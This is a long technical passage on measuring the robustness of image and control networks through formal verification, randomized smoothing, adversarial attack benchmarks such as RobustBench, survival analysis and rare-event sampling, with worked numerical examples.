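The network outputs "stop" if the score is above zero. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, both neurons produce 0.2, and so the score is 0.2. Can changes of up to 0.1 in each brightness flip the answer? The simplest method, interval bounds, goes as follows:

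1. The brightness a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The difference a − b lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and so does h₁.
3. The sum 2b − a lies between 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The ReLU removes the negative part, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
4. The score therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.7.

This range includes negative scores, so it settles nothing. The bounds are too pessimistic because they combine the lowest h₁, which requires a bright b, with the lowest h₂, which requires a dark one. The verifier now splits the problem at h₂, the neuron whose sum can have either sign. (Within the limit a − b is never negative, so h₁ is simply a − b.)

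- If 2b − a is zero or more, the score is (a − b) + (2b − a) − 0.2 = b − 0.2, which is at least 0.1.
- If 2b − a is negative, the score is a − b − 0.2. In this case a is greater than 2b, so a − b is greater than b, and the score is again above 0.1.

The answer is "stop" in both cases, so the verifier returns "proved". With a limit of 0.3 it would return a counterexample, such as a = 0.30 and b = 0.15, where the score is −0.05. The answer first flips at a limit of 0.2. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, call this threshold the critical epsilon of the image. Interval bounds without splitting would have proved the answer only up to a limit of 0.04, so a failed proof attempt is only weak evidence that a network is fragile.

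The third possible result is a timeout. A real network can have thousands of neurons whose sign is undecided, and each split can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Modern verifiers need fewer splits because they bound each neuron by a formula in the inputs instead of by two numbers. They can then account for b pushing the two neurons in the example in opposite directions.

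### Collision avoidance and bearing wear

Katz and colleagues developed their verifier for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu uses the position, heading and speed of another aircraft to choose among five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Engineers had checked earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give a wrong advisory between the simulated cases.

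Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, which they proved for all 42 networks to which it applied. Checking another property took about 110 hours of computing and timed out on four networks. A third property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. A fourth failed because of an error that simulations had also revealed and that retraining was meant to fix. They also tested robustness around five individual inputs. Three withstood every perturbation up to 0.1, the largest limit tried, and the other two had thresholds for failure between 0.025 and 0.05.

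Each of the ten properties covers a whole region of possible encounters, so they are stronger than robustness around a test input. Engineers could write them down because the five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed.

These questions have since become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The questions covered the property that the 2017 verifier could not resolve at all.

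The European regulator, EASA, has also examined these methods. *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises its 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace of a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly endanger a flight. The study concluded that formal methods can supply evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. Collins Aerospace (2023) proposed formal methods as a means of complying with those objectives. EASA chose drone collision avoidance as one of three test cases for a follow-up project.

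Collins Aerospace also contributed networks that estimate bearing life to the competition. The questions cover robustness when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the sensor readings change. In 2026, seven tools answered all 62 questions, proving that the property held in 45 and finding counterexamples in the other 17.

### What current verifiers can settle

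The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months by its developers with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

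The winner's results vary greatly between benchmarks:

| Subject | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
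| Road signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Factors other than network size evidently also make proofs difficult. Some of the proofs for VGG-16, a large image classifier, cover changes to a single pixel, which leave most of the network's calculation unchanged. The transformers are far smaller, but their internal functions are harder to bound than ReLUs, and every pixel could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The road-sign benchmark uses networks that round most of their weights to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of its 45 cases, though they involve only three images per network.

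The share of questions solved does not measure how robust the networks are, because the designers of several benchmarks chose hard questions. For the transformers, they removed the images that a simple method could prove safe and nearly all those that an attack could break.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers rejected 94 of the fourth-placed tool's answers and one of the winner's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A false proof could hide a hazard, and it is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which can be exposed by running the network on it. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. There is some reason to doubt this result, because ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere and the transformer benchmark contains hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

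Rounding is a subtler problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Close to a decision boundary, the network's answer can therefore depend on the software that runs it. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for models of any size because it only requires running the network, whereas verifiers have to analyse its internals. Engineers make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, classify them with the original model, and take the most common label. This procedure defines a new classifier, called the smoothed model, and the robustness guarantee applies only to this classifier.

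Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each pixel, and p the probability that the original model labels a noisy copy correctly. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that, with two classes, no perturbation with an L2 distance below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed model's label. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

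The proof relies on overlap. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, many of the noisy copies of the shifted image could equally have come from the original, so the share of correct labels cannot fall far. For the least favourable model imaginable, it falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which reaches one half exactly when r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Until then the correct label keeps its majority.

Engineers don't know p exactly, so they estimate it from samples. If the model labels all 300 noisy copies of an image correctly, the zero-failure rule gives p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the radius of 0.58 holds with the same confidence. With 100,000 correct copies, the radius rises to about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, around ten could be false.

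A radius of 0.58 is small for an image. Within that radius, an attacker who brightens every pixel of a 100 by 100 greyscale picture equally can add at most 0.0058 to each, or about one and a half of the usual 255 brightness levels. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but also hides details that the model needs.

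The method also takes a lot of computation in use. A car that processes ten images a second and takes 1,000 noisy copies of each has to run its network 10,000 times a second. If it runs the original model once per image to save time, it loses the guarantee.

### From certified accuracy to a failure share

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier or smoothing certificate proves that no perturbation within a set limit changes the classification. Subtracting it from 100% gives an upper bound on the share of test inputs for which the model can fail under perturbations within that limit. The share of test inputs on which an attack within the same limit succeeds gives a lower bound.

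For one competition benchmark, researchers trained six networks specifically to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues do not give the last column, but it follows from the others. The failure share is highest if the model can fail on every timed-out image and lowest if it can fail on none.

| Images and L∞ limit | Correct without perturbation | Certified | Timed out | Worst-case failure share |
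|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 27.4% to 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 25.4% to 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 63.2% to 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 69.8% to 72.2% |

The wider network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the network in the first, but the timeouts could account for the entire difference, and the wider network may even be more robust. Certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the number of timeouts.

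The test images are also only a sample. At a failure share of 34%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points for 10,000 independent images and about 9 percentage points for 100. If the 18 VGG-16 cases were a random sample, proving robustness in all 18 would still be compatible with a failure share of up to 15% among other such cases.

A certificate covers every distribution of perturbations within the limit, so the same figures apply to natural perturbations. If c is the certified accuracy under the operational profile, then

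P(failure) ≤ (1 − c) + P(perturbation exceeds the limit).

This bound holds for random noise but is often very loose, as it was for the toy sign detector, and probabilistic bounds can be much tighter. Even so, the 34% bound for the best network in the table is sobering, because Pai's lenient requirement for an airport-sign detector was a miss rate of 10% per image. A detector for a few kinds of sign might do better than a classifier of ten kinds of photograph.

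All of these numbers depend on the chosen limit. Kielhöfer and colleagues suggest fixing the tolerable share of failures instead, for example at 5% of correctly classified images, and reporting the largest limit at which the network stays within that share. In their experiments, they needed about 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or about 100 if they assumed a particular shape for the distribution of critical epsilons.

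### Networks with a table of known errors

Engineers can also list a collision-avoidance network's errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026) trained networks to reproduce the advice tables of two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared each network with its table at every grid point and stored each disagreement, with the correct advice, in a smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

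The networks were right at 99.65% of the grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, which leaves roughly 7,500 and 810,000 errors to store. The complete systems take up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, compared with at least 4 gibibytes for a full table, and their advice matches the original at every grid point. A system with a poorly trained network would be just as correct but would need a larger table of errors.

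This design catches all the network's known errors, but the guarantee holds only on the grid. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, and the grid for turns covers the full circle of directions with only 41 values, about nine degrees apart. An earlier version, by Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, divided a reduced set of situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check each box as a whole, which also covers the values between grid points. Both versions hold the aircraft speeds constant for turns. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the real ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

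A safety net does not correct faulty sensor readings either. If a perturbation shifts the measured position to another grid point, the system gives correct advice for the measured position rather than the true one. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images. Even the ten-pixel toy sign would have about 10²⁴ possible images at 256 brightness levels per pixel.

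### Rain, stickers and unseen inputs

Most proofs about images concern small, independent changes to pixels. The largest limit in the certified-accuracy table, 8/255, is about 3% of the brightness range, and a passing cloud can easily change brightness by more than that. Because a cloud changes many pixels together, engineers can describe its effect with a few numbers, such as the amount of shading. They place a second network or a formula in front of the model to turn these numbers into a perturbed image, and the verifier then covers all values of the numbers.

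In one competition benchmark, a generator network slants handwritten digits, and entrants try to prove that a model is robust to the slant. The winner proved robustness in 64 of the 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other 8. The same method could be applied with a generator that adds rain, but the proof would cover only the rain that the generator can produce. Showing that this resembles real rain would require measurements in real rain.

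In another benchmark, the verifier has to prove that an indoor object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by, for instance, 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but a camera on a moving car would need proofs for much larger movements, since a car at 50 km/h covers 10 micrometres in less than a microsecond. One reason the benchmark keeps the movements so small is probably that it converts each one into a separate range for every pixel, which admits many images that no camera movement could produce.

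A sticker is easier to describe because the pixels under it may take any value while the others stay fixed. But the verifier needs a separate proof for each position, and an 8-by-8-pixel sticker has 3,249 possible positions on a 64-by-64-pixel image. Letting pixels take any value also tends to make the bounds loose.

These proofs start from sampled images, which is the hardest objection to answer. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks. For the bearing-life estimator, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) reduced properties that should hold everywhere to a representative set. With images, engineers cannot even write down such a property, because no formula defines which pixel patterns show a stop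 sign.

A vehicle could instead compute a certificate for each new image while driving, for example with randomized smoothing, and slow down when it fails to obtain one. This would remove the dependence on sampled images. But the vehicle has no correct label for a new image, so the certificate would only show that small perturbations cannot change the model's prediction, not that the prediction is correct.

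## Laboratory attack tests

When a verifier runs out of time, testers can still attack the model. An attack searches within the perturbation limit for the change that most increases the model's loss. It works on models of any size and often takes a few seconds per image or less. If it succeeds, the testers have an image that the model gets wrong.

Attackers with access to the model's internals can calculate a gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The simplest attack, the fast gradient method, calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and often repeat the process from several random starting points. Attackers who can only submit images and see the labels can estimate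 the gradient by comparing the labels for many similar images.

The two-neuron network from the section on proofs shows why the number of steps matters. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, its score is 0.2, and perturbations of up to 0.3 can make the network fail. At the starting point the score depends only on b, so the fast gradient method darkens b by 0.3 and leaves a unchanged. The score then rises to 0.3, because the second neuron switches off along the way and the first responds to the growing contrast. An attack that recalculates the gradient every 0.05 changes direction when the second neuron switches off. After a dozen steps it reaches a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, where the score is zero and the network no longer outputs "stop". Testers who used only the fast gradient method would have recorded this image as robust.

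### Failures against the perturbation limit

Accuracy under attack, also known as robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. The attack success rate usually leaves out inputs the model got wrong before the attack, so the two figures need not add up to 100%.

Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images without any perturbation. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At an L∞ limit of 8/255, one attack causes the model to misclassify 150 of the other 950 images, and a second attack causes it to misclassify 170. Both attacks succeed on 90 images, so at least one succeeds on 230. The attack success rate is 230/950, or 24%, and accuracy under attack is 720/1,000, or 72%. Averaging the accuracies under the two attacks would give 79%, which is too high because an image counts as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

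A verifier then proves that the model is safe on 600 of the images. That leaves 120 undecided, and the worst-case failure share has a limit on each side:

share wrong or broken by an attack ≤ worst-case failure share ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

28% ≤ worst-case failure share ≤ 40%

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, and anyone can check it by running the model on the perturbed image. If an attack fails, the image is not proven safe, since the search may have missed a failure. Better attacks can therefore only raise the lower bound on the failure rate, and better verifiers can only reduce the upper bound. If a stronger attack breaks 40 of the undecided images and a longer verifier run proves another 30 safe, the range narrows to between 32% and 37%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about three percentage points at either end, so the range for other images of the same kind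 is roughly 29% to 40%.

Testers can repeat the exercise at several limits and plot the results as a curve. Before the stronger attack and the longer verifier run, the example might look like this:

| L∞ limit | Wrong or broken | Undecided | Proved safe | Worst-case failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5% |
| 2/255 | 110 | 30 | 860 | 11% to 14% |
| 4/255 | 180 | 70 | 750 | 18% to 25% |
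| 8/255 | 280 | 120 | 600 | 28% to 40% |
| 16/255 | 560 | 340 | 100 | 56% to 90% |

With a perfect attack, the curve would show the share of images whose critical epsilon is at or below each limit. It would never fall as the limit grew, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and it would reach 100% once the limit was large enough to turn any image into any other. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends such curves partly to check the attack. If the curve dips, or levels off well below 100%, the attack is faulty and the model may be less robust than it appears.

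### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Researchers have repeatedly mistaken a failed attack for evidence that a model is robust. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker. Perturbations that made the models fail still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. The three researchers designed attacks around each of the seven defences and broke six completely and one partially.

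An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. After 2018, developers of defences increasingly ran adaptive attacks on their own work, but they did not always try very hard to break it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which their developers had already tested with some adaptive attacks.

One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, a network in which each layer keeps only its strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the output at nearby points. An attacker can get around this by estimating the general trend from many nearby points. According to the public leaderboard RobustBench, one such network classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly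 and 18.50% under a standard set of attacks. More persistent attacks reduced this to 7.40%. On another version of the network, the adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

### RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time and differ from one defence to the next, which makes their results hard to compare. Francesco Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020 to provide a common test. According to its website, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was unclear which methods worked and which only led to overestimates of robustness. Croce and colleagues test every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. They restrict the kinds of model they accept, because defences that merely disable gradients could score well on a fixed test without being robust. They also invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks, and list the lowest accuracy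 that any attack has produced for each model.

Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. These are the leading entries from selected years, with an ordinary model for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy without perturbation | Best known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
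| Best of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still led in April 2026, when the table had no newer entries. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images, compared with 50 million for the 2023 model. Even so, for at least 26% of test images, some perturbation within the limit makes the model fail.

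The runner-up shows that a small gain can disappear under an adapted attack. It uses MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. When its developers added MeanSparse to the leading model, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the add-on then reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original model's score. The add-on didn't necessarily make the model less robust, because an equally determined attack on the original might lower its score too.

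Such corrections are rare. The best known accuracy is more than 0.2 percentage points below the AutoAttack result in only 5 of the table's 99 rows. This may mean that AutoAttack is hard to beat on the models that RobustBench accepts, or that few people have tried to beat it on most of them.

One entry, a small network from 2020, also comes with a proof and so illustrates the two-sided bound. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its worst-case failure share lies between 67.36% and 67.76%. AutoAttack can have missed failures on at most 0.4% of the images. That is encouraging for AutoAttack, but the network's developers trained it to make proofs easy, and such networks may also be easier to attack reliably. The leading model's failure share is probably close to 26%, but the leaderboard gives no upper limit because it lists no certificate for that model.

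### Failures per second

All these results are shares of images, while safety standards mostly set limits per hour. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University in Sweden, brings together several attempts to bridge that gap. In the first, published in 2023, Charles Meyers, Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth tested hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on two image classifiers, using 100 images for each attack. They counted the misclassifications and divided them by computing time:

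failure rate = misclassified images / seconds needed to classify all the images

Under attack, the models failed roughly 100 times per second on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 times per second on handwritten digits. The researchers compared these rates with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 and concluded that every configuration fell far short. No defence helped against all the attacks.

The 2023 study uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second for life-threatening situations, but IEC 61508 sets its limits for continuously operating systems per hour. The study's limit equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which meets only the lowest level, SIL 1. The thesis lists classes with similar powers of ten, but per year. The classifiers would still fail if the units were corrected, since even 0.1 failures per second is 360 per hour, or 36 million times the loosest limit for SIL 1.

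A more serious problem is that the failure rate depends on the processor. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 attacked images. If the processor takes 0.2 seconds for the whole batch, the failure rate is 100 per second. If it takes two seconds, the rate is 10 per second, although the model makes the same mistakes. A processor a thousand times slower would improve the result by three safety integrity levels. The researchers noticed a similar effect in their own data, where defences that lowered the failure rate did so largely by slowing the model down.

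They acknowledge that faster hardware would produce more failures per second, and take this as a sign that computing power cannot fix the weakness. That is true, but the failure rate per second still doesn't measure safety. In a car, the camera determines how many images arrive per hour, and the road determines how many of them matter. A faster processor is just idle for longer between images. Pai avoids this problem by multiplying the failure probability per sign by the number of signs per hour.

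Meyers and his co-authors mainly want a quick way to compare models and reject bad ones. They estimate that an ordinary test would need between ten million and a trillion images for every change to the software, whereas an attack can expose failures with a hundred. Measuring in seconds also puts the attacker's effort and the developer's effort on the same scale. They argue that dust, lens flare or a faulty sensor could produce a harmful perturbation by accident, so the failure rate under attack estimates an upper bound on the rate in ordinary but adverse conditions.

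The method is a reasonable way to compare models under the same attack on the same hardware, though accuracy under attack would be about as useful. It cannot show that a model is safe, because dividing by time adds no information about rare failures. After 100 images without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 3% per image. A high failure rate under attack also does not show that a model would fail often in ordinary use, as the toy sign detector illustrates.

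### When an attack gives an upper bound

Attacks give an upper bound on real failures only if the real perturbations lie within the limit that the attack explores and the attack finds nearly all the failures there. If only the first condition holds, the share of inputs that fail naturally and the share that fail under attack are both below the worst-case share, but either could be larger.

Changes to an image outside the laboratory often exceed the limit used in attack tests. Snow on a stop sign changes the covered pixels by far more than 8/255, so a test with that limit doesn't measure how well a model recognizes signs with snow on them. A model could have excellent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and still miss those signs.

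The second condition is hard to confirm without a certificate. In the 2023 study, the researchers acknowledge that their attacks are not the best possible and may underestimate the failure rate. As they point out, this strengthens their conclusion that the models are not robust in the worst case, because better attacks would only make the results worse. The measured rate is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate.

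Even when both conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to use. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinary classifier, the bound was 100%, although mild random noise rarely caused an error.

### Survival analysis

The Umeå group later turned to survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, applied it to the time T that an attack needs to cause a misclassification. The survival function

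S(t) = P(T ≥ t)

is the probability that the model has not yet failed after t seconds of attack. The hazard at time t is the rate at which attacks succeed at that moment, among those that have not succeeded before.

The researchers mostly used accelerated failure time models, in which every setting of the network or the attack stretches or compresses the time scale:

S(t) = S₀(t/φ), where φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

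S₀ is the survival function of a baseline configuration. The values x₁, x₂ and so on describe settings such as the number of layers or the size of the perturbation, and the researchers estimate the coefficients θ from the experiments. If half of attacks succeed within one second in the baseline configuration and φ is 2, half succeed within two seconds in the new one.

They fitted these models to tens of thousands of experiments with networks of 18 to 152 layers, four defences and six attacks. One of the best-fitting models had a concordance of 0.92. Concordance measures how well a model predicts which configurations last longer, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Deeper networks lasted longer, mainly because they took longer to process each image.

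The researchers also divided the training time per image by the expected time to a successful attack. If the ratio is well above 1, breaking the model takes much less time than training it does per image, and they recommend discarding the model. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher counts as broken once an attack on it becomes practical. All the configurations did very badly against the fast gradient method and its many-step version.

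The ratio usefully shows how little effort attacks take, but defences that need a lot of training score worse on it. The study left out training on attacked images because it takes so long. Developers used that method to produce the leading model on RobustBench, so the study's finding that defences achieve little doesn't cover the most successful kind.

*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of graphics processor, using only the fast gradient method. Accuracy under attack fell to about the level of random guessing and hardly differed between processors, but the estimated survival time varied by around 20% in either direction. The time the network took to classify images predicted survival almost as well as the size of the perturbation did.

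The researchers conclude that the cheapest processor, designed for running models rather than training them, produces more robust models. They say this advantage remains after accounting separately for its slower speed, and suggest that the extra numerical precision of the other two processors only adds noise. But if accuracy under attack is the same, the processors differ only in time. The fast gradient method performs a single step whether or not it succeeds, so its duration depends on the network and the hardware, not on how hard an image is to attack. The researchers also divided each batch's time evenly among its images, so they had no survival times for individual images.

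In tests on ten sets of 100 images, Meyers and colleagues report that predicted and observed failure probabilities differed by only about one percentage point. They contrast these sample sizes with the many millions of images that an ordinary test needs to confirm a failure rate of one in a million. The figures are not comparable, because an error of one percentage point is 10,000 times as large as that failure rate. The survival model therefore could not be used to distinguish a system that meets such a target from one that misses it by a factor of a thousand.

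Survival analysis makes more sense with a measure of effort that doesn't depend on the processor. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to language models and counts turns of conversation instead of seconds. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations that an attack on a language model requires, because attacks with the same number of queries can differ in computation by orders of magnitude.

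The number of attempts may matter most when an attacker can only send inputs to a system. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success regardless of the earlier ones, the probability of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. An online service could reduce the risk by blocking users after ten suspicious attempts. A carmaker has less control, because an attacker can buy the same model of car and practise on it in private.

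## Statistical sampling of random perturbations

To estimate how often natural perturbations such as vibration and sensor noise make a model fail, testers can draw perturbations at random and run the model on each one. This works on models of any size and requires no access to their internals. But it takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare, and the estimate depends on the distribution of perturbations the testers choose.

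### From one image to a dataset

Let s(x′) be the highest score that the model gives to any wrong class for a perturbed image x′, minus the score of the correct class. The model fails when s(x′) is zero or more. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, defined the failing share at one image as an integral:

1 − PR(x, ε) = ∫ 1[s(x′) ≥ 0] · p(x′) dx′

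Here PR is the probabilistic robustness, p is the stated distribution of perturbed images within the limit ε, and the term in square brackets counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For a dataset, Zhang and colleagues average PR over the n test images that the model classifies correctly without perturbation:

PR(dataset, ε) = (1/n) · Σ PR(xᵢ, ε)

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) develops a related measure of risk for perturbations that arise by chance rather than from an adversary.

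A few fragile images can determine the average share of perturbations that cause failure. If that share is one in a billion for 99 images and 10% for the hundredth, the average is 0.1%, nearly all of it from the one image. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, observe that ordinary sampling can therefore measure the average, while the share for a single robust image may be far too small to measure this way.

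### The cost of plain sampling

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, testers draw N independent perturbations, count the number k that cause a failure, and estimate the failure rate as k/N. With 20 failures in 10,000 samples, the estimate is 0.2%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

The relative error of such an estimate is roughly 1/√k, so an error of about 10% takes 100 failures. If the true failing share is p, testers have to draw about 100/p samples to see that many. In 2018, Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million samples on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, the cost for a single image would be:

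| Failing share | Samples for about 100 failures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 100,000 | about a minute |
| One in a million | 100 million | 20 hours |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | over two years |

Even if no failures occur, the zero-failure rule requires three billion samples for a bound of one in a billion, and these would take 25 days per image.

### Multilevel splitting

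Webb and colleagues reduced this cost with adaptive multilevel splitting, a descendant of a method that Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw N random perturbations from the stated distribution and calculate s for each.
2. Rank them by s, which measures how close they are to causing a failure, and keep the top tenth. The lowest score among those kept becomes the first level.
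3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N samples again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below the level or the perturbation outside the limit. After enough steps, the copies are spread over the region above the level almost as if they were new random draws from it. (If the distribution is not uniform, the rule for accepting a step also takes into account how likely the new perturbation is.)
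5. Rank the samples again, set a higher level and repeat. Stop when at least a tenth of the samples are failures.

The failing share is the product of the shares that passed each level:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Nine levels with a share of 0.1 each give a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Estimating it takes about 80 million runs of the model with the settings that Webb and colleagues used, 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per copy. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than 100 billion runs to reach the same error.

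The toy sign detector from the first section, which fails if all ten pixels are below 0.45, makes a convenient check because its exact failing share is 1 in 1,048,576. The closer the brightest pixel is to 0.45, the closer the detector is to failing. With a very large number of samples, splitting would proceed like this:

| Level | Brightest pixel at most | Share that passes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
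| 1 | 0.559 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.480 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.463 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0.4502 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.954 | 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ |

If no perturbation within the limit causes a failure, the levels keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the product falls below a chosen minimum and estimate the failing share as zero, which does not prove that no failures exist. In one experiment they set the minimum at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A probability that small has little meaning for a real camera, because the noise is far more likely than that to differ from the assumed distribution.

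### Agreement with formal verification

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion samples missed failures in 8 of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, whereas splitting took about three seconds.

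They also tried larger image classifiers, where splitting agreed with plain sampling whenever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. They had no independent check for rarer failures, and later work suggests that one was needed. In 2023, Tit and colleagues ran the same splitting code on a handwritten-digit classifier and found that its estimates were far too low unless each copy made at least 500 steps per level. On ResNet18, a photograph classifier, the code estimated the failing share as zero even with many samples and steps, although other methods found failures.

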